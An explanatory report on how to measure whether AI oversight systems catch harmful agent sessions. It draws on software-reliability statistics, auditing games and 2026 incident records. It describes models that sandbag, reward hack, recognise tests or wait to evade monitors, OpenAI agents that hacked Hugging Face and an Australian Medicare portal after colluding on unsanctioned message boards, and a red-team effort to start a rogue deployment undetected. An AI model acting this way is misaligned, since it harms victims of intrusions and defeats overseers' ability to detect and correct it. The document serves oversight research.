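The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Programs from both universities shared these faults, so the teaching at one university cannot explain them. Knight and Leveson raise the possibility that ordinary testing catches the faults peculiar to one program and leaves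 behind the subtle misunderstandings that many people share.

Their experiment used short programs written for one problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing them of misdescribing it. Other researchers' experiments later confirmed the main result. Knight and Leveson did not call the use of several versions worthless, but said it may be less reliable than calculations that assume independent failures would predict.

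Two monitors can miss the same harmful sessions even when their developers have nothing in common, because some sessions are harder to catch than others. Suppose one harmful session in ten is subtle, and each monitor misses half of the subtle ones, independently at random, but catches all the rest. Each monitor then misses 5% of harmful sessions. Both miss the same quarter of the subtle sessions, or 2.5% of all harmful sessions, which is ten times the 0.25% given by multiplying their overall miss rates.

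AI has revived this question. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started generating many versions of a program because language models make it cheap. Monitors built on one language model, or trained on similar data, may well have more in common than the 27 students did. A developer that claims credit for several layers should therefore test them on the same harmful sessions and publish how often they fail together.

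Testing the whole system also needs many more trials than testing each part. Sixty clean trials per monitor would support a miss rate under 5% for each of two monitors, and multiplying those rates gives 0.25%. Supporting 0.25% directly would take about 1,200 trials, with at least one monitor catching the session in every trial. A developer that multiplies the rates is assuming that the monitors miss independently, instead of collecting most of that evidence.

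### The limits of testing alone

Two papers from 1993 explain how badly testing falls short when a system must be extremely reliable. Both concern systems such as aircraft controls, which were usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

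Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long it would take to check a similar target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would fail about once in ten billion hours. A tester would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for a failure when running one copy, and 114 years when running 10,000 copies.

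They also argued that engineers could not avoid this problem by combining several less reliable versions, because no feasible amount of testing could show that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers who ran the system for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. They might then assume independence and calculate a failure rate hundreds of times lower than the real one. Proving that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as proving that the whole system is reliable enough.

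Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They considered an observer who begins with no opinion about a program's reliability and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A system that has run for a year without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another year without failure. Showing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours would take a billion failure-free hours of testing.

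Fixing the faults that testing finds does not rule out rare failures, because the faults that show up most often are usually removed first, leaving the rarer ones. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. *CUBICS* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate the performance of machine-learning components, calls it impractical to prove by mileage alone that self-driving cars avoid rare catastrophes.

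Littlewood and Strigini criticised aviation's approach at the time, which was to demand reliability too high for anyone to verify and then certify the software on the basis of good engineering practice. They preferred to design the wider system so that no single program has to be that reliable. They cite draft British nuclear guidance under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands (occasions on which the software has to act), however good it seemed. A plant that needed more protection would need separate safety mechanisms.

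An AI oversight system is more like a reactor's emergency shutdown than an aircraft's controls, because it is needed only when a session is harmful, which happens about ten times a month in the running example. If the whole system failed to stop one harmful session in 10,000, one would get through about every 80 years. Supporting a failure rate that low would take around 30,000 trials without a failure. A developer could probably automate those trials for the monitor, but not for the human reviewers. With 300 times as many sessions and the same rates of harm and failure, a harmful session would get through every three or four months.

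Computing power has thus made the number of trials less of an obstacle than it was in 1993. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made this point about software in general and denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can prove. They argued that as testing gets cheaper, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the judge of right and wrong answers can be trusted. For planted sabotage, that judge is whoever decides what counts as harmful.

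### Adding other evidence

Bayesian statistics can partly make up for the shortage of trials. An assessor starts with a prior, which is a degree of belief based on other evidence, and raises or lowers it based on the test results.

For example, an assessor who has studied the monitor's design might be 90% sure that it misses no more than one harmful session in 10,000. She thinks that if she is wrong, it misses one in 100. A monitor that bad would pass 300 trials only about 5% of the time, so a clean run would reduce her doubt from 10% to about 0.6%. But if the alternative were a monitor that misses one in 1,000, it would pass 74% of the time, and the same clean run would only reduce her doubt to about 8%.

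Conservative Bayesian inference was developed for assessors who cannot say exactly how likely they think each possible failure rate is. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, and the method finds the worst conclusion consistent with them. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many demands an assessor would need to see handled without failure to be about 99% sure that the next 46 would be too. If she treats every failure rate from zero to 100% as equally likely, she needs 4,602. If she states only how much of that belief falls within each of three ranges of failure rates, she needs 46,861 in the worst case.

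The totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320 if the software fails once. Both figures follow a cautious rule under which fixing the fault earns no credit and the earlier results still count. With some starting beliefs, no amount of failure-free running after a failure would be enough.

This is a good answer to the claim that quantifying reliability is hopeless, but the assessor still needs a well-founded prior. Salako and Muhammad concede that the partial priors will strongly influence the result for the most demanding requirements. In an example from the 1993 paper, an assessor who can test for only 1,000 hours can conclude that the typical time to failure is around a million hours only if she believed it before testing.

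A developer's past success is only modest evidence that its next system will meet its target. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone with no initial opinion about a method who sees it succeed n times out of n should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a company's last five monitors all met their targets, the formula gives the next one a six in seven chance, about 86%. This assumes that the new monitor is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure such similarity in software.

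Strong claims are easiest to justify for the simplest parts of the system. If a rule that blocks all outgoing traffic is short, engineers may be able to analyse it thoroughly enough to have good reason to think it contains no faults, but they cannot do this for an AI model that reads transcripts. A developer could therefore defend stronger claims about its access limits than about its monitor.

### The cases have to resemble real ones

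All of these calculations assume that the trials are independent and come from the same population as the real cases. Planted sessions can easily violate both assumptions.

If testers make 300 planted sessions by changing the file names in ten basic scripts, they may have run closer to ten trials than 300. Ten clean trials only support a miss rate under about 26%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlations between failures can produce dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) also reports the odd result that a very long clean run can eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence, unless she has reason to think the software may be fault-free. When results tend to repeat,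 a long run of successes may reflect that tendency more than the quality of the software.

A monitor's overall detection rate also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of password thefts but only 60% of sabotaged safety tests. If nine in ten planted sessions are thefts and the rest are sabotage, it will catch about 95% of them. If four in five real harmful sessions are sabotage and the rest are thefts, it will catch only about 68%. Reporting each kind of harm separately would expose the weakness, but the developer would still have no figures for kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant.

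Instead of planting cases, an auditor could read a random sample of real sessions that the monitor did not flag. Those sessions are realistic, but harm among them is extremely rare. If the auditor read 3,000 and found nothing wrong, that would show only that fewer than one in 1,000 is harmful, so the monitor could still have missed about 1,000 harmful sessions in the month.

### When the agent can choose its moment

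The standard calculations treat failures as chance events with a fixed probability. That is reasonable for an aircraft program that receives its inputs at random, because its faults don't depend on whether inspectors are present. It is much less reasonable for an agent that can respond to its circumstances and might behave differently during an inspection.

If the agent recognised 99% of the 30,000 clean sessions as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 300 are informative, and they support a failure rate of "under 1%" instead of "under 1 in 10,000". Researchers have measured this evaluation awareness in current models, but testers cannot use an estimate of how often a model recognises tests to identify which sessions to discount. An agent might also behave well in every test, recognised or not, because it is waiting for an opportunity that no test offers. In that case, testers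 could not put a limit on what it might do later, however many clean sessions they observed.

The monitor's figures are also less reliable if an agent can choose how to misbehave. Locking 19 of a building's 20 doors would stop a burglar who tries one door at random 95% of the time, but it wouldn't stop one who knows which door is open. Similarly, a 95% detection rate is an average over the planted sessions, and an agent that learned which actions the monitor misses could use only those.

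Harmful sessions also don't have to arrive at a steady ten a month. Agents that run on the same model may respond the same way to the same opportunity, so a year's 120 harmful sessions could all happen in one weekend. That would overwhelm a team that reads 50 flags a week.

Testers therefore need to combine random trials with a deliberate search for the worst case, in which a skilled team tries to get past the monitor. If the team has not succeeded after six weeks, the developer has evidence about attackers with similar skill, knowledge and time, though no formula like the rule of three converts that evidence into a failure rate. Testers can also hide their checks in the agents' ordinary work. The more closely a check resembles a real task, the harder it is for an agent to behave well only during tests.

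### After a change

Test results apply to the version that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. The only way they could see to gain confidence in a repair was to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure. On that view, after OpenAI patched the exploit that METR and Redwood found, the system needed a new round of tests as well as confirmation that the old exploit no longer worked.

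The monitor's detection rate can change even if nobody modifies the monitor. When a developer switches its agents to a new model, the agents may write differently, work faster or find new ways to do harm, and the 30,000 planted sessions may no longer resemble anything the agents would do.

Researchers on self-driving cars have looked for ways to avoid discarding all earlier safety evidence when the software changes. Salako and Muhammad describe work that applies evidence from the old version to the new one, on the assumption that the change was an improvement. They also describe staged deployment, which limits exposure at first and expands it as safe operation builds confidence. An AI developer could similarly give a new model narrow permissions for its first few weeks. But an agent that can choose when to misbehave might wait until its permissions widen, so a first stage without failures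 would be weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for a car.

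## Controlled experiments on models, monitors and human reviewers

Testers can plant cases and count how many a monitor misses. They can use the same method to measure how often auditors and human reviewers miss a fault or report one that isn't there.

Researchers use auditing games to test auditors. The organisers deliberately build some models or pieces of work with faults, and usually some without. Auditors investigate them without knowing which are which, and the organisers compare the auditors' answers with the truth.

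### Games with guilty and innocent models

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a language model with a hidden objective. They had trained it to reward hack, which means seeking high scores through shortcuts instead of doing its tasks properly, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered it. The exercise included no models that were built to look suspicious but had no hidden objective, so it shows little about how often the teams would have wrongly accused one.

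The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a later game about sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability, and added models that did not sandbag. A developer fooled by sandbagging might release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged, and the organisers could switch their missing ability back on, which proved that it was still there. The other three performed normally, though two of them had odd habits, such as changing languages in the middle of their reasoning.

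A second small team had 160 person-hours to work out which of five models were sandbagging. To win outright, the auditors had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to both sandbaggers and no more than 50% to any other model, and support their accusations with evidence that a referee could follow. They judged only one model correctly, whereas clearing all five without testing them would have been correct for three. They were more than 90% sure that each of the three other models was sandbagging, and the only model they considered fit for release was a sandbagger. One of their methods, which searches a model's internal activity for signs of deception, had correctly flagged a sandbagger, but it had also raised false alarms, and the auditors didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

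The organisers then gave the auditors another 80 person-hours and let them train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question brought back its full ability. The same training sometimes improved innocent models, so an improvement did not prove that a model was sandbagging. The auditors caught the sandbagger they had cleared earlier and dropped their suspicion of one innocent model, but they also lost confidence in their correct accusation of the other sandbagger. They had run out of time to try this training on the test where that model was underperforming. Their final score was two out of five.

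Taylor and colleagues concluded that sandbagging is easier to remove than to detect. They advise developers to use training to remove any sandbagging before measuring models' abilities, even if nobody can tell which models need it. They also warn that ten models (counting five from a practice game) and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate. Their red team trained the models directly to underperform, as a malicious developer might. A model that began sandbagging without being trained to could be easier or harder to catch.

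Anthropic got a much better score in January 2026 with an easier target. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two that were not saboteurs. An automated auditing agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real pre-release audits, then had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly and was more than 97% confident about each of the three saboteurs.

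The agent on its own exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always marked the incriminating transcripts correctly, but lost this evidence when it averaged the scores and summarised thousands of transcripts in one report. Bowman found the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself. The filters and summaries between a monitor and its human reviewers could lose evidence in the same way.

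Treutlein and colleagues claim only that their audit would catch a model that sabotaged Anthropic openly. They had not trained the saboteur models to hide from auditors, and one of these models wrote about its hidden goal in its reasoning. The game was harder than a real audit in one respect, because even the models that were not saboteurs misbehaved more than the models Anthropic sells.

The way test models are trained to misbehave can affect an audit's results as much as the auditors' skill does. Sheshadri and colleagues gave 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, to models trained in four different ways, producing 56 models. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. Averaged over the sets of tools it used, the investigator succeeded 51% of the time with the easiest type of training and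 22% with the hardest. Nobody knows which type most resembles a fault that a real model might develop. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that an earlier agent uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. The same doubt applies to that result, and its significance depends on how hard the behaviours were to find.

### Sabotaged research

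The reviewers in an oversight system usually judge a record of what an agent did, not the model itself. Redwood Research tested a similar task in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026). A human researcher played the part of a misaligned agent, carrying out ten new AI safety projects honestly and then repeating them while trying to reach a false conclusion without getting caught. This produced ten honest records and 12 sabotaged ones.

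Twenty-five auditors did 104 audits, each limited to 90 minutes of active work. They had the final report, the code, a log of file changes and commands, and two audits written by an AI model. They could also use AI assistants and rerun experiments with unlimited computing power. The organisers told them that each record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged.

Even so, the auditors could barely tell sabotaged projects from honest ones. They were more suspicious of a sabotaged project than of an honest one only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The uncertainty range is 37% to 77%, so they may not have done better than chance. At one threshold, they would have caught 51% of the sabotaged projects and wrongly accused 31% of the honest ones. If only one project in 100 were sabotaged, about 98% of their accusations would be false, because of the same base-rate problem that affects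 monitors.

The auditors were worse at explaining what was wrong. The saboteur had planted 33 flaws, and auditors who encountered a flaw fully identified it only 17% of the time. No auditor found even part of the explanation for 16 of the flaws. In one project, four out of five auditors identified a major flaw but all five missed two others, so auditors need to keep looking after they find a serious problem.

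The best AI auditors probably did better than the humans, even though they could not run experiments. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 73% on the comparison where humans scored 59%, and fully identified 32% of the flaws. The differences are uncertain because there were only ten projects. All the human and AI reports combined still did not fully explain 13 of the 33 flaws. Shenoy and colleagues also point out that a developer who relies on AI auditors must either be able to trust them or design the audit to stay safe if they are untrustworthy.

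The researcher predicted fairly well which sabotage would be hard to find. No human or AI auditor identified any of the flaws in the two attacks the researcher had rated hardest. Two attacks are a small sample, but the result supports the earlier warning that an average detection rate can be too optimistic when an adversary chooses how to attack.

This saboteur knew the honest result before starting the dishonest version, an advantage a real saboteur might lack. When Redwood researchers tried to predict the results of six of the projects, they got only about 40% fully right, so a real saboteur might struggle to know which way to push a result. But if honest research surprises experts this often, a surprising result is poor evidence of sabotage.

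The projects were also much bigger than most agent sessions, so a reviewer might do better on an ordinary session, though she would probably have less time. If the team in the running example spent 90 minutes on each of the roughly 200 flags it reads every month, it would need 300 hours, or about two full-time reviewers.

### What spoils a score

The score in such an experiment can be wrong even if everyone follows the rules. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists five hazards that evaluators should check for and warns against testing with a weak set-up. The playbook is mainly about measuring what models can do, but each hazard has an equivalent when an AI model plays the attacker in a test of a monitor.

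| Hazard | Example in a test of a monitor | Effect on the monitor's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The attacking model tampers with the scoring instead of getting past the monitor | Too low |
| Refusals | The attacking model declines to attack | Too high |
| Contamination | The monitor's training data included the planted cases or close copies | Too high |
| Broken problems | The planted sabotage does nothing, and testers count the monitor's silence as a miss | Too low |
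| Sandbagging | The attacking model recognises the test and holds back | Too high |
| Weak set-up | The attacking model has poor tools or too little computing time | Too high |

OpenAI cites cyberattack tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a tenfold increase in the models' computing budget improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so a report that no attack succeeded should state the attackers' budget.

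METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, meaning that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated, or "reward hacked", on some of the tasks it appeared to have solved. Excluding those successes cut the estimate to about six hours.

A developer might use the lower capability score, which excludes the cheating, to argue that its agents cannot yet carry out long, complicated sabotage and that a modest oversight system is therefore enough. But the cheating is also evidence that the model will break rules to achieve a goal, which is a reason for better oversight. Evaluators who exclude cheating from a capability score should report it separately as a finding about behaviour.

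The correction also depends on evaluators noticing the cheating and agreeing on how to count it. METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable. An auditor who published only one of them would have hidden how much the estimate depends on the way cheating is counted.

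Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research created a test in which GPT-5.5 could understand that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly, so it showed no sign of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. But in 52% of those samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in a comparison set.

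The result shows only that GPT-5.5 did not sandbag in a test that it often seemed to recognise. The 52% may be too low, since evaluators can only count the suspicions that a model writes down. Recognition is a worse problem for tests of oversight, because if an agent recognises a drill and behaves well, the monitor has nothing to detect. The developer then doesn't learn whether the agent would misbehave or whether the monitor would notice.

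Testers also have to specify what they mean by evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring it in open models and found that the results were only weakly correlated. For instance, a model may react to a test without mentioning it, or show internal signs of recognizing a test that have little effect on its answers. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) adds that a model's behavior depends on what it takes the test to be for. Models that treat a prompt as a test of their abilities are more likely to comply with it. Reducing the overall rate of awareness may therefore leave the type that matters unchanged.

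Researchers disagree about how bad the situation is. According to NPR, Dan Selsam of OpenAI has written that evaluators are losing the ability to test models that believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood has doubts about how far test results carry over, but he told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to serve long-term goals. Both could be right, since such evidence may become harder to collect for later models.

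### Human reviewers when harm is rare

Reviewers may dismiss flags that are correct. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in airport security and cancer screening, where people search for targets that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

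The effect also appears among experts doing their real jobs. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, took 100 old mammograms, half with confirmed cancers, and slipped them one at a time into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months so that only about 1% of the images showed cancer. None of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case, and together they missed 30% of the cancers. Months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one session, knowing it was an experiment, and missed only 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic.

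The two conditions differed in setting as well as in the number of cancers. One was ordinary work and the other was a laboratory exercise, which could explain part of the gap. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the gap, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a patient's health is at stake.

People miss rare targets mostly because they demand more evidence before saying "yes", not because their eyesight or skill gets worse. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a consistent finding of earlier research. In many experiments, feedback seems to strengthen the tendency to miss rare targets. Someone who hears after nearly every case that "no" was correct learns to keep saying "no". The effect largely disappeared in some experiments without feedback. Feedback that exaggerated people's misses made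 them report too many targets.

In the running example, fewer than one flagged session in 100 is harmful, about the same rate as in the clinic. A developer that tested its reviewers on transcripts, half of them harmful, might measure a miss rate of 12% when the rate at work was 30%. Those exact percentages may not apply, since the experiments used images and reading a transcript is a different skill, but the test would still be a poor guide to real performance because reviewers miss more harmful sessions when such sessions are rare.

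The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including working in pairs and forcing people to slow down. Only one increased detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy, short bursts with many targets and feedback on each answer, also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting extra cases to keep people alert did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. Planted cases are still useful for measuring reviewers' performance, but a developer shouldn't assume that they also improve it.

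In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), groups of people who voted usually made fewer errors than individuals, but the groups also missed more targets when targets were rarer. In one condition, voting increased misses because individuals missed more than half of the targets. If three reviewers miss harmful sessions independently, a majority vote misses about 22% when each reviewer misses 30%, and about 65% when each misses 60%. A developer with weak reviewers would do better to escalate a session whenever any reviewer is worried about it, and accept the extra false alarms.

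### Working with automated advice

Reviewers can trust an AI model's summary too much or too little. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their AI investigators trusted summaries too much. Those given summaries from an earlier automated audit succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 36% for those without. The investigators that read the summaries asked the model about a third as many questions, and half of them used those questions to check the summaries' ideas instead of forming their own. These investigators were AI systems, but a tired human reviewer might easily do the same.

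The human auditors in Redwood's game made the opposite mistake at least once. One of the AI-written audits that Redwood gave them had fully identified a planted flaw, but none of the auditors who studied that project found even part of it. To learn how well a reviewer performs with an AI summary, a developer therefore has to test the two together rather than separately, including cases where the summary is wrong.

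Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for such a test. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that were writing code. They ran tests and inspected the results but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their ability to find defects varied a lot from task to task, but their confidence stayed about the same. An auditor could not tell from a log that a reviewer had checked the right thing, even if it showed that she opened every file and approved the work with 90% confidence.

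### Designing a better test

Testers of a whole oversight system should plant harmful cases in the agents' sessions, where real ones would begin. If they hand finished transcripts to the reviewers, they skip the monitor, the filters and the summaries, any of which might have lost the evidence. They should also include harmless cases that look suspicious, because otherwise a reviewer who flagged everything would get a perfect score.

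Neither the reviewers nor the staff who run the monitor should know which cases are planted. Taylor and colleagues required their auditors to report any information that leaked to them. Hiding the purpose of the test also helps. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an AI agent on websites with manipulative designs, but the researchers did not tell them the study was about manipulation. A warning would probably have made them more careful than usual.

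Testers have to reveal at some point that a case was planted. In the mammogram study, radiologists learned this as soon as they tried to file an abnormal report, so nobody called in a patient who didn't exist. A developer could do the same when a reviewer escalates a session, but it would then not learn how quickly staff stop an agent. To measure that, it would need to let some drills continue until staff stop the agent.

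Planting cases at a realistic rate is the most time-consuming requirement. If planted cases made up 1% of the 200 flags that the team reads each month, testers could use only two a month and would need two and a half years to collect 60. If the reviewers missed 18 of those, the measured miss rate would be 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 43%. Planting ten a month would shorten the test to six months but might make the reviewers more alert.

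If the monitor judges each session separately, the rarity of harmful sessions does not affect how likely it is to catch one. Testers can therefore give it thousands of planted cases in a day, and only need to space them out when testing human reviewers.

Before a test begins, testers should define what counts as a correct answer as well as the score required to pass. Taylor and colleagues did both. Shenoy and colleagues gave full credit only if the auditor's proposed fix would have solved the problem. Even that standard was generous, because auditors often expressed little confidence in the right diagnosis and listed wrong ones beside it, so a safety team reading their reports might have fixed the wrong thing.

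Auditors also can't be tested again on the same cases once they know the answers, and success on those cases with a new method is less convincing. After their game, Taylor and colleagues found several methods that might have helped, but they do not treat this as strong evidence that the auditors could have won. A developer that wants to retest its oversight system every few months will need a steady supply of new cases from people outside the team that runs the monitor.

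Even a test with all these features may use faults that are easier to find than real ones. The models in these games learned their bad behaviour through deliberate, often narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually. A high score shows that auditors can find faults of that kind, but a low score is more informative because auditors who miss a fault planted by colleagues have little reason to expect to find a subtler one.

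A fall in visible misbehaviour is ambiguous too. METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, because OpenAI had detected other misbehaviour by the model during internal use and told METR about it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, a traditional evaluation before release cannot rule this out, which requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

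## Incident records and outside reviews inside AI companies

Tests with planted cases show how an oversight system handles invented harm. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations, and the records of those incidents show how long a developer can take to notice harm that wasn't planned as a test. Outside researchers also spent time inside AI companies that year, examining monitoring systems, internal code and records of agents' actions.

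### How long the harm went unnoticed

Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI's agents carried it out from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that a swarm of its own agents was probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

In June, another OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts.

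Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed breaches that happened during tests. The two OpenAI cases are useful to compare because a different party noticed each one.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | Who noticed first | When the victim knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | Hugging Face | By 16 July |
| Medicare portal access | 19 June 2026 (Australian time) | By 12 August | OpenAI, in a retrospective review | 10 September, when OpenAI emailed the government |

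OpenAI took about nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to trace it to its own agents, and up to 54 days to find the Medicare access. It then waited at least 29 more days to tell Australia. A better monitor would not have shortened that last delay, because OpenAI already knew about the access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

Both cases look very slow compared with the incident in which OpenAI's monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes. An average over such different events would not help predict the next one. It would be more useful for a developer to publish separate times for noticing an event, tracing it to an agent, stopping the agent and telling the victim.

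Albanese said the Australian investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Perhaps nobody would have found it if OpenAI had not looked back through its records. The late discovery is evidence that live monitoring either failed or didn't cover the agent. But OpenAI's logs were good enough for it to find the breach weeks later, and an auditor should give credit for that.

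### What the record leaves out

Incident records include only events that someone noticed, so a short list may only mean that the developer missed others. A developer that doubles its monitoring coverage will probably find more incidents even if its agents behave no worse, so a longer list can reflect better monitoring.

The average of the known delays is also too low, because incidents that take longer to discover are more likely to be missing from the record. If another event like the Medicare access happened on 1 December and OpenAI took 54 days to find it, the event would not enter the record until late January, so an average calculated at the end of December would leave it out.

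A second, independent search gives a rough idea of how many events are missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose the monitor finds six harmful sessions in a month, an auditor searching by other means finds five, and three are on both lists. The auditor found three of the monitor's six, so her search seems to catch about half of what is there. If her five are half of the total, there were about ten. In general,

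total ≈ (number found by the first search × number found by the second) ÷ number found by both

The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same easy cases, which is likely when both rely on the same logs.

In neither of the two OpenAI incidents did the developer and the victim both detect the event independently. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents only after the victim had gone public, and Australia learned of the Medicare access only because OpenAI told it. Two cases are far too few for an estimate, and with no overlap the formula would divide by zero. Still, if developers and victims were both good at spotting these events, they would probably notice the same ones more often.

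It is also unclear what should count as one incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a test of hacking skill in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. An incident list could record this as one incident or as 700.

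The agents also influenced one another. Of the 533 agents active on the board after the attack sped up, more than 90% quickly joined in. The rule of three assumes that the risk in each session is independent of the others, which was clearly not true here.

Outside evaluators who rely on a developer's incident records can miss incidents that those records leave out. METR was partly reassured about OpenAI because the company had noticed and reported misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Updates* page lists that evaluation under 26 June. A week earlier, an OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal, which OpenAI discovered only in a later review. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to an internal store of software packages. OpenAI later said that agents in training had been using unsanctioned message boards since May.

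METR could judge OpenAI's vigilance only by the incidents that OpenAI had noticed and shared. Even good reports of such incidents are weak evidence about any that a company missed. METR's reassurance may still have been reasonable for GPT-5.6 Sol, because about 95% of the agents in the July attack used a different model, which OpenAI never intended to release.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in a personal retrospective on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and perhaps the last. METR's worry about models that learn to avoid detection also applies to incident records.

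### Four reviews from the inside

METR took part in four reviews in 2026 that gave outsiders much more information than a published incident list does. The broadest was the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company before writing the public one. It assessed whole companies instead of individual models about to go on sale, and it designed the exercise to be repeated periodically.

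One METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's agent monitoring and security systems. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, his task was to imagine he was an evil version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and work out how to start a "rogue deployment" without getting caught. METR uses that term for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. An Anthropic employee initiated the exercise, which was separate from the four-company assessment, and Anthropic provided staff to answer questions throughout.

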